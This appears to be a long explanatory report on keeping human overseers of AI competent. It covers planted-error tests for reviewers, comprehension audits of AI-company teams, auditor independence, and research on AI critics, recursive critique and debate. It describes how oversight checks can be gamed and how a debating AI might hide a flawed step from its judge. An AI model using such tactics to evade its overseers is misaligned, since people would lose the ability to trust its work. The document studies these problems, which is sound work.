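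Reviewers can also learn to recognise the planted errors. An engineer may notice that they arrive on Monday mornings, or that they all affect a part of the code that nobody else is changing. Errors written by one AI model may share a style. The company can vary the errors' source and timing, and it can ask reviewers afterwards which changes they thought were tests. If reviewers guess well, their scores are no longer good evidence of how they review ordinary work.

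The programme itself probably doesn't need to be secret, as long as people can't tell which cases are planted. Airport screeners know that their system plants images, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. An engineer who could lose her job over missed canaries has reason to hunt for canaries and neglect other faults. Rahman's solution has the same problem, since large rewards for catching planted errors also give reviewers a reason to learn what those errors look like.

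A company could reduce these problems by reporting results only for whole teams. This would protect individual engineers, and each estimate would be more precise because it would use more cases. But a team's average could hide one engineer who approves everything, and the company would not know whom to retrain.

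## Who examines the reviewers, and who audits the examiners?

Nuclear operators and airline pilots in the United States must practise and pass tests regularly to keep working. The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers but does not say how they should stay competent or who should test them. The comprehension audit, a proposed oral examination for people responsible for AI-written work, would fill part of this gap at AI companies. Nobody has tried it yet, and someone would also need to check its examiners.

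### Rules that keep people in practice

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires an operator at a US nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 to 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short can return only after the plant certifies that her qualifications are current and that she has worked 40 hours of shifts under another operator's direction. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over to the next shift.

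Hours on shift count the same whether or not there is an emergency, so the hours alone don't show that an operator could handle an emergency. Gan and Gan note that each year every licensed operator must also pass an operating test and practise certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

Airline pilots have a lighter practice rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* bars them from serving unless they have made three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who has lapsed must requalify under a check airman, a pilot authorised to examine others, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* The session must include an engine failure during take-off and an instrument approach down to the lowest permitted limits.

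Three landings exercise only some of a pilot's skills. They give little practice in navigating without a map display, for example, a cognitive skill that pilots seem to lose under automation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, estimates that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time. In 2013 it encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and in ordinary service.

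Congress later requested a review of the FAA's oversight. The US Department of Transportation's (DOT) own auditors, its Office of Inspector General, published the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). AINonline's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) quotes their finding that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitor automation or fly by hand. The FAA had recommended more practice in manual flying, but according to Gan and Gan, the auditors also found that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

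Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should ensure a stated level of unaided detection until help arrives. Counts of shifts or landings are easy to verify but only loosely related to that goal. The regular proficiency tests that both professions also require are more closely related to it.

The subscription company could combine a practice quota with a test in the same way. Each engineer might review 20 changes a quarter with the AI reviewer's verdict hidden, and take a yearly test with planted errors. An engineer who missed her quota would work beside a practised colleague before approving changes alone again. The company should record the unaided reviews automatically, or it may know as little about how much its engineers practise as the FAA knew about how much pilots did.

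### What the AI Act leaves open

Article 14 of the AI Act covers how developers design high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage if an automated part failed.

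These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Billing software would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a loan would.

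The draft Act already had this gap. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the draft required competent overseers without naming any qualifications or certificates. Laux allows that such a broad law may not be able to do more while no standards for effective oversight exist. That seems fair for the content of a test, since a radiologist and a loan officer need different ones. But a broad law could still require organisations to test their overseers somehow and report the results. Laux recommends something similar, that the technical standards written under the Act should make organisations disclose how well their overseers perform.

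The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a wider critique in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper, which does not interpret the Act, lists assumptions about human overseers that often turn out to be false, including that they have the authority to intervene. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Even an adviser who could pass a competence test might therefore have been unable to correct the algorithm's mistakes.

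Overseers may also put their employer's interests first. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. One version of the system reduced bias and another did not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS therefore wants regular outside audits of the oversight itself. Auditors would look at how much people depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether they should record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases.

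The 95 percent rate at which officers follow VioGén is hard to interpret. If VioGén were right 95 percent of the time, perfect officers would follow it at that rate. Careless officers who overrode it at random one time in 20 would have the same rate but correct almost none of its errors. An auditor has to find out whether officers overrode the system in the cases it got wrong, which requires some cases with known answers.

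*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, a training certificate is only a reason to expect effective oversight. But issuing certificates is much cheaper than measuring harm prevented, so organisations may settle for certificates unless a regulator asks for more.

### An examination without AI help

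Bodkin and colleagues designed the comprehension audit for frontier AI companies, where people increasingly approve code and experiments they have not read closely. The auditors examine what the responsible people understand about the work, and read the work itself mainly to prepare their questions.

Auditors begin by choosing a contribution, a piece of work that changes what the company sells or believes. It could be a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment, and it may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did. Auditors may choose a contribution because it is important or new, or because people seem to have reviewed it lightly. They should also choose some at random so that the company can follow trends.

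The auditors study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions before they tell the team anything. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody on the team has time to learn what they should already know. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team may use software, including AI, to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Team members must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after the work was finished.

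The required depth depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and why it behaves as it does |

At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. If an expert has left the company, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the team about two months to rebuild the missing knowledge.

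Suppose auditors at the subscription company choose a change to how it calculates refunds. The engineer explains the overall design well. The auditors then ask what happens when a customer who paid with a discount code cancels halfway through the month. If no one on the team, including her, can answer without asking the AI, the team has a gap in deep understanding. Bodkin and colleagues give a similar fictional example in which a team answers questions about the architecture adequately but fails on a follow-up question.

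A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a smaller gap by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap fails the team. The company must then pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. A team that does not hold the meeting on time faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until the meeting takes place. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

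These consequences distinguish the proposal from most existing measures. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on how often people step in to correct AI agents, but neither has named a level at which it would slow down.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of the work, so they need to know how large a sample will reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and *n* independently chosen ones all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

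P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 10 percent of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure, n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or 21.9, so they need 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues' figures, in the middle three columns of the table, fit this formula and are based on auditors recognising every failure they meet. The last column gives the figures if auditors recognise only 70 percent of failures, which multiplies f by 0.7.

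| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance | For a 90% chance, if auditors recognise 70% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 65 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 32 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 12 |

Even if 12.7 percent of a company's work would fail an audit, 22 audits would all pass about one time in 20. A company with 22 passes can therefore be fairly confident that its people understand most of their work, but not that they understand nearly all of it.

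The sample also misses most failures. If the company produces 1,000 contributions and 100 of them would fail, 22 audits will find about two. The EDPS objects to sampling in general because harm may occur before anyone looks and errors outside the sample go unnoticed. Comprehension audits are therefore better at revealing that a company's understanding of its work is declining than at stopping a particular faulty release. If auditors use warning signs to pick likely failures, they will find more of them with the same number of audits, but they can no longer use the results to estimate how common failures are.

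The formula also requires auditors to sample each contribution separately, from across the whole company. If they examined 22 contributions from only three teams, they could easily miss a fourth team that understood almost nothing.

### Objections to comprehension audits

No company has yet run a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They propose a three-month trial without binding consequences, in which two auditors would conduct 22 audits. The trial would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours of the company's staff time. The auditors would grade each meeting separately, and one criterion for success would be that they agree at least 90 percent of the time.

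As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, a trial that found few gaps would be ambiguous. The staff might understand their work well, or the audit might be bad at detecting when they don't. Researchers could tell which by including some teams known not to understand the work. For example, they could give engineers a contribution they had never seen, let them study it for the length of the notice period, and have them pose as the responsible team. If the auditors passed many of these teams, a pass in a real audit would be weak evidence that a team understands its work.

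Such a test would also help answer the objection that people will cram. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and written records made during the work. These defences are probably good enough for a contribution of hundreds of code changes, but a capable engineer might still learn a small contribution overnight. The company would then at least have someone who understood it, though too late to affect the decision to approve it.

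Under the table of required depth, teams have to explain what they built, how they tested it and what they found. Researchers could reasonably have been asked for the same explanation before AI wrote the code. Some critics might object that this is unreasonable because nobody fully understands modern AI models, but teams don't have to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour.

The audit could also turn staff into scapegoats for systems they can't control. Bodkin and colleagues want the company to protect participants from discipline and retaliation, and they place responsibility on the whole team and its managers. This helps, but a team whose failure has just delayed a major release will still feel some pressure. Some pressure may even be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked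 more and showed less automation bias.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that people still need to understand work that an AI reviewer has checked, because nobody has proved AI review adequate. That is a good reason for caution where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it is less persuasive for routine work, where a company can measure an AI reviewer's error rate and compare it with its engineers'.

A more serious limitation is that understanding a piece of work is different from finding its faults. Under the proposed grading criteria, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension. An engineer who can explain every line of the refund calculation would pass, even if she didn't know that it breaks an unwritten rule. A team could also fail the audit even though a simple test shows that its sorting routine works. The audit tests understanding, which most human reviewers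 need, but a company would still have to measure separately how many faults its reviewers catch.

### Who checks the auditors

Someone also has to check the auditors' verdicts. Bodkin and colleagues give this job to an audit review board, which could be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors, or a team inside the company. The board hears appeals, normally by reviewing the notes or recording of the original meeting, and it can send in a second team of auditors. It also watches for signs of poor auditing, such as parts of the company that auditors never examine, standards that differ between auditors, or too much reliance on AI.

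Relying on AI could become a problem for auditors for the same reasons as for engineers. Auditors can use AI to prepare for a meeting, as long as they understand the work well enough to question the team and justify their verdict. Many auditors would presumably come from the AI companies, since few other people have the expertise. If researchers at those companies stop reading code, the next generation of auditors will have had less practice at it too. Two auditors who lack the same knowledge could agree on every grade and both be wrong, so meeting the trial's target of 90 percent agreement would not rule out shared mistakes.

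Incentives are the other weakness. Laux observes that developers can choose their own auditors under the AI Act's system of outside assessment, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Rotating auditors reduces this temptation, but it also removes people just as they have come to know the system. Laux suggests a compromise of some rotation and a minimum standard of competence. Bodkin and colleagues would go further and legally require outside audits by auditors the company does not choose.

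Financial auditing has longer experience of these problems. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditors had approved its accounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit US public companies. Its inspectors review some of each firm's finished audits to check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The board's staff reported that the auditors lacked enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors deliberately include risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But the inspections found many weaknesses that the firms had not fixed before signing.

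The inspections were also vulnerable to cheating. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million. Senior staff had obtained the board's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and the firm had revised its records of some of those audits. Some of its auditors had also cheated on internal training exams. A comprehension audit would have the same weakness as the inspections, because a team that learned early which contribution the auditors had chosen could prepare for the questions.

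### Auditors inside AI companies

Governments have begun to consider who should be allowed to audit AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers who proposed comprehension audits, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to license private regulators to check whether developers follow the rules. California legislators introduced two bills along these lines in 2025. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, and Senate Bill 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Bodkin and colleagues mention Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in 2026, among the laws leading AI companies to adopt more formal safety procedures.

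Requiring auditors to be licensed or registered can exclude people with obvious conflicts of interest, and the threat of losing that status gives auditors a reason to be careful. But having a licence does not show that an auditor can tell a team that understands its work from one that has only rehearsed. To check that ability, the licensing body would need something like the nuclear operators' annual test, using teams or cases whose correct grades it already knew.

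In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI pledged to match this. Anthropic also called for governments to make such evaluators compulsory. This access would make comprehension audits practical, because auditors need to see code, experiments and internal plans for months at a time. Neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand their work.

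The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues warn that few organisations can audit the few leading AI companies, and that these organisations mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation. An evaluator who reported that a team did not understand its own model could lose access and have almost nowhere else to work. Officials were in a stronger position when they found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand, because Congress had requested their review and the FAA could not dismiss them for their findings.

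## Can AI critics and debaters help people judge work beyond their skill?

AI critics and debaters can help people judge work they could not do themselves, but the measured gains are modest, and each method needs a person skilled enough to settle part of the question. In recent experiments, people judged more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides, but they did not improve overall when one AI argued for an answer researchers had assigned it. When the AI gave its own answer and was usually right, people with extra AI help were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

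Researchers study these methods under the name scalable oversight. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than people, citing Amodei and colleagues (2016) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also includes cases where human supervision is scarce. The subscription company could have either problem. Its AI might write a tax calculation that nobody there fully understands, or more code than the engineers can read.

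Much of this research aims to train AI, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. A mediocre judge can still be useful for training, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. But the engineer needs to be right about the particular change she is approving.

The methods generally assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, call this the principle behind training on human feedback. The assumption holds for a sorting routine but not for every task. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, AI models that could solve 60 to 74 percent of the problems judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly, though a judge choosing between two verdicts can often be right by guessing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a less encouraging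 result, in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

### Critiques written by AI

The simplest aid is an AI critic that reads the work and describes any faults it finds. Suppose the critic reports that a billing change charges the annual fee again when a customer switches plans in December. The engineer can then test that one case instead of searching 600 lines for an unknown fault.

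The reviewer still has to tell real objections from invented ones. If she can't, and accepts them all, the critic's output determines the decision. If the critic finds nothing, she has to search the whole change herself, and the lack of objections gives her a reason to search less carefully.

Elasky and colleagues cite studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, though the critiques also described some problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so better critics may only keep pace with the work they review.

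Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model solved programming problems or grid puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the judge did better with the critic than when the first model only defended its own solution. Its approval rate for faulty solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and it rejected about as many sound ones.

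In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge also checked less. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the solution on its own in 67 to 82 percent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

Where the critic did help, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic. The company probably doesn't need a long argument between AI systems, since replies after the first critique added no measurable benefit. All of these judges were AI models, though, and people may be more or less willing than models to check a critic's claims.

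### Criticising the critique

If the engineer can't check the critic's objection, she might be able to check another AI's comments on it. Wen and colleagues propose that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the work itself, and that each further level is easier still. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments instead of reviewing the details.

In the first tests, people judged other people's work. Thirty-two graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, handled 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some answered a question directly. Others saw two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. For a critique of critiques, a person also saw two such critiques before answering. The last column below shows the accuracy of a majority vote among people who wrote ordinary critiques, for about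 the same total effort as one critique of critiques.

| Subject | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 60.8% |
| School maths | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8 min) | 78.7% (13.9 min) | 84.4% (10.3 min) | 84.4% |
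| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7 min) | 75.0% (16.0 min) | 79.7% (15.0 min) | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% (16.3 min) | 84.4% (15.5 min) | 85.9% (12.6 min) | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, confidence rose or stayed the same, and people usually took no longer. But the last two columns are nearly the same. The largest difference, in maths, is fewer than three questions out of 64, and in Chinese there is none. Much of the improvement may therefore come from pooling several people's work, which the company could do more simply by taking a vote.

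Wen and colleagues added a third level of critique in English and maths. Accuracy rose again, to 67.2 and 93.8 percent respectively, and the average time fell to about 14 minutes in both. The third level beat the best equal-effort vote by only about two or three questions in each subject.

The researchers then gave the same people AI-written answers and critiques on harder questions, which the AI answered better than the people did. The researchers left out questions that the AI always or never got right. The table shows people's accuracy, with the AI's accuracy at the same level in brackets.

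| Subject and AI model | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% (46.1%) | 53.1% (47.7%) | 56.3% (50.8%) | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% (63.3%) | 68.8% (61.7%) | 70.3% (64.1%) | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% (52.3%) | 59.4% (61.7%) | 67.2% (64.8%) | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% (65.6%) | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (68.0%) | 71.9% |

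The claim does not hold at every level here. In three of the four rows, people did worse at the last level than at the one before. In the fourth, they did worse when judging critiques than when judging answers, then improved. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect more levels to keep helping.

Most of the improvement came from simply seeing the AI's answers. In English with the larger model, people's accuracy rose from 34 to 67 percent, but they would have reached about 66 percent by trusting the AI's answers. The maths results are better evidence of judgement, because at the first two levels of judging, people were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the AI work they were judging. They took 15 to 25 minutes per question, usually no longer than when they answered alone.

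AI models gained much less from criticising their own critiques, and in most tests they struggled to beat their first answers. Wen and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on harder questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, it reached the right answer 55.5 percent of the time. At the third level of critique, where it compared one right and one wrong judgement, it did so 52.3 percent of the time. When both answers or both judgements were wrong, it reached the right answer about 1 percent of the time.

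At each level, the person still has to understand the question well enough to choose between two explanations. If two AIs give opposite answers about whether a refund rule covers annual customers, a third AI's commentary may make the disagreement clearer, but the engineer needs to know the rule or where to look it up.

### How debate works

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, sets two equally capable AI systems against each other:

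1. The judge receives a question with two possible answers, and each AI argues for one of them.
2. Each AI reads the other's argument and replies to it, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The judge, who may know much less than either AI, decides which answer is right.
4. If the aim is training, the developer rewards the AI that won.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, the AI arguing for the right answer has an advantage, and training should favour honest arguments.

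Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a change can charge customers twice in the month they switch plans. The first AI argues that it can't, because the software cancels the old invoice before issuing a new one. The second replies that the software cancels only unpaid invoices, so a customer who paid on the 1st and switched on the 10th would pay again. The first answers that a later step refunds paid invoices. The second points to a line of code that makes this step skip anyone who paid with a gift card.

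The engineer can now read that line, or run one test with a gift card, without understanding the rest of the change. She still needs to read code well enough to see what the line does, and to know whether customers who paid by gift card should get a refund.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail if a wrong argument has a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing AI can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, an AI might defend a tax calculation with 100 steps that all look right, though one is wrong. Its opponent may have good reason to doubt the result but be unable to identify the faulty step, so the judge has only a suspicion to weigh against a detailed argument.

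Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed prover-estimator debate in response. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. If each of the 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being right. The two AIs can then examine the smaller claims in the same way.

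Small errors in the estimates can matter a lot. If each step had a 99.9 percent chance of being correct instead, the whole argument would have a 90 percent chance. The protocol's guarantee therefore assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences, but in some long arguments it does.

Mathematical guarantees like this also tend to idealise the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate make the judge an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. The paper instead treats the person as the judge and uses two error rates for each round, one for how often a check would pass a false claim and one for how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

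The second rate depends on the engineer's skill. Suppose that a check done correctly passes 20 percent of false claims and that she makes a mistake in 10 percent of checks. A false claim then passes one round at most 30 percent of the time, and three independent rounds at most 2.7 percent of the time. If she loses skill and makes mistakes in 40 percent of checks, the limit for three rounds rises to 21.6 percent, even though the AI and the procedure have not changed.

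### What happens when people judge debates

The first experiments had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that short debates in 2022 did not help people answer difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage.

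Part of that benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and hid nothing from them, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. An engineer with access to all of the code also has nothing hidden from her, but if she has no time to read most of it, a debater that quotes the right line can still tell her something new.

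Two newer studies asked people to choose between true and false claims and recorded their answers before and after an AI's arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued both sides of a claim or only one, and people could ask questions. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 507 people considered claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

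| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but the judges still made many mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' study, the people who read a debate started with accuracy about 10 points lower than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. They finished less than 8 points above chance. When the researchers included judges from another experiment who had also read debates, accuracy was somewhat higher, at 61.3 percent.

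A single adviser can mislead a judge. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge kept the right answer only 49 percent of the time. Among judges with mainstream views, those who stayed wrong gained more confidence after hearing one adviser than after a debate. Sceptical judges improved with either kind of help, and the advantage of debate among them could be due to chance.

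Carro and colleagues found that confident verdicts after a debate were more likely to be right. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of verdicts were that confident. The company could let engineers decide the cases they are confident about and send the rest to a specialist, though 75 percent accuracy is still poor for billing changes.

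Combining verdicts also helped. When votes were weighted by each member's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent after members read the debates. Discussion did not improve on people's earlier individual judgements.

Both studies also compared debate with a weak alternative, because the researchers made the single adviser argue for a wrong answer about half the time. An AI reviewer that gives its own verdict and is right 90 percent of the time would be much more useful than such an adviser. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the first model defend the answer it had chosen, but their judges were AI models. The most relevant evidence on human judges comes from Recchia and colleagues.

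### More confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues asked whether people can improve on an AI they know is usually but not always right. Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people who talked to an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that people did worse on factual questions after longer conversations. Some of the earlier success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the AI. That strategy stops helping once the AI can correctly answer every question they can.

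In the first of two new studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the AI's own answers were 75 percent accurate. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It did seem to help when the AI's answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

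In 72 cases, people got the right answer even though the AI's answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they noticed contradictions in the AI's answers, worked out the right answer by questioning the AI in different ways, or did both. These methods may fail with a newer model whose wrong answers are consistent.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, did about 20 minutes of online research, and then gave a final probability. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them find mistakes in its answer. The AI's answers were again 75 percent accurate.

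The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who did not. In the first of the study's two waves, people with the questions did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped.

In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. People may have become surer of the AI's conclusion each time they confirmed any part of its reasoning.

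An engineer could make the same mistake with a billing change. The AI reviewer's report might have the right function, tax rate and starting date but the wrong conclusion about who pays. If she runs out of time after confirming the first three, she may be more confident in the approval than before she looked. Some increase in confidence is reasonable when an AI is usually right and most of its reasoning holds up. The participants' confidence rose more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so their research did help somewhat.

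Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and were right 73 percent of the time on average. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. This suggests that differences between people can matter more than the kinds of help in this study, but the group is too small to show that AI help held the best researchers back.

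Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten a modern AI giving a human judge the answer it preferred. The experiments by Rahman and Carro and their colleagues don't provide such a test, because their single advisers argued for assigned answers.

### Asking specialists smaller questions

Another way to use limited skill is to ask each person only about their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

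At the subscription company, an AI reviewer might have to say whether a billing fault comes from the tax, discount, refund or currency rules. For each fault, the company picks one of its four specialists at random and asks whether the cause lies in her field. If she says no, she has ruled out one option. A correct AI never chooses an option that she has correctly ruled out. An AI that is wrong still avoids it two times in three on average, because it could have chosen any of three wrong options. With K options, if q is the share of these cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out option,

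accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If the AI avoids the ruled-out option 95 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85 percent. The company can make this estimate without knowing the true cause of any fault, but it needs about 3.4 times as many cases to be as precise as it would be with known causes.

Each specialist has to know only one field, but know it well. Each percentage point of error in q causes three points of error in the estimated accuracy. The true cause also has to be among the four options. And since the result is an average over many cases, the engineer can't tell from it whether to trust the AI about a particular fault.

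### How much skill the judge needs

These experiments mostly measure whether AI help improves a person's verdict now, not whether people could still judge after relying on that help for years. Each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked for several weeks, but the main analyses compare groups of people and the stages of answering each question, not early questions with later ones.

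The comparisons of people with different skills are also limited. Rahman and colleagues grouped their judges by belief rather than ability. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people with better numeracy were somewhat more accurate, but numeracy did not predict the results once the researchers accounted for other factors. In their second study, experience of medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen questions to be difficult for people without specialist knowledge, so these results are weak evidence of how much better an experienced engineer would judge a debate about code than a newcomer would.

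Research with AI judges suggests that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. Kenton and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debate can reduce accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters or is the same model. Yet the human judges in Carro and colleagues' own study improved, even though the gap between them and the AI was presumably the largest. If people also need a minimum level of skill to judge debates well, an engineer could fall below it after years of judging debates instead of reading code, particularly if she also learned to program by delegating to AI.

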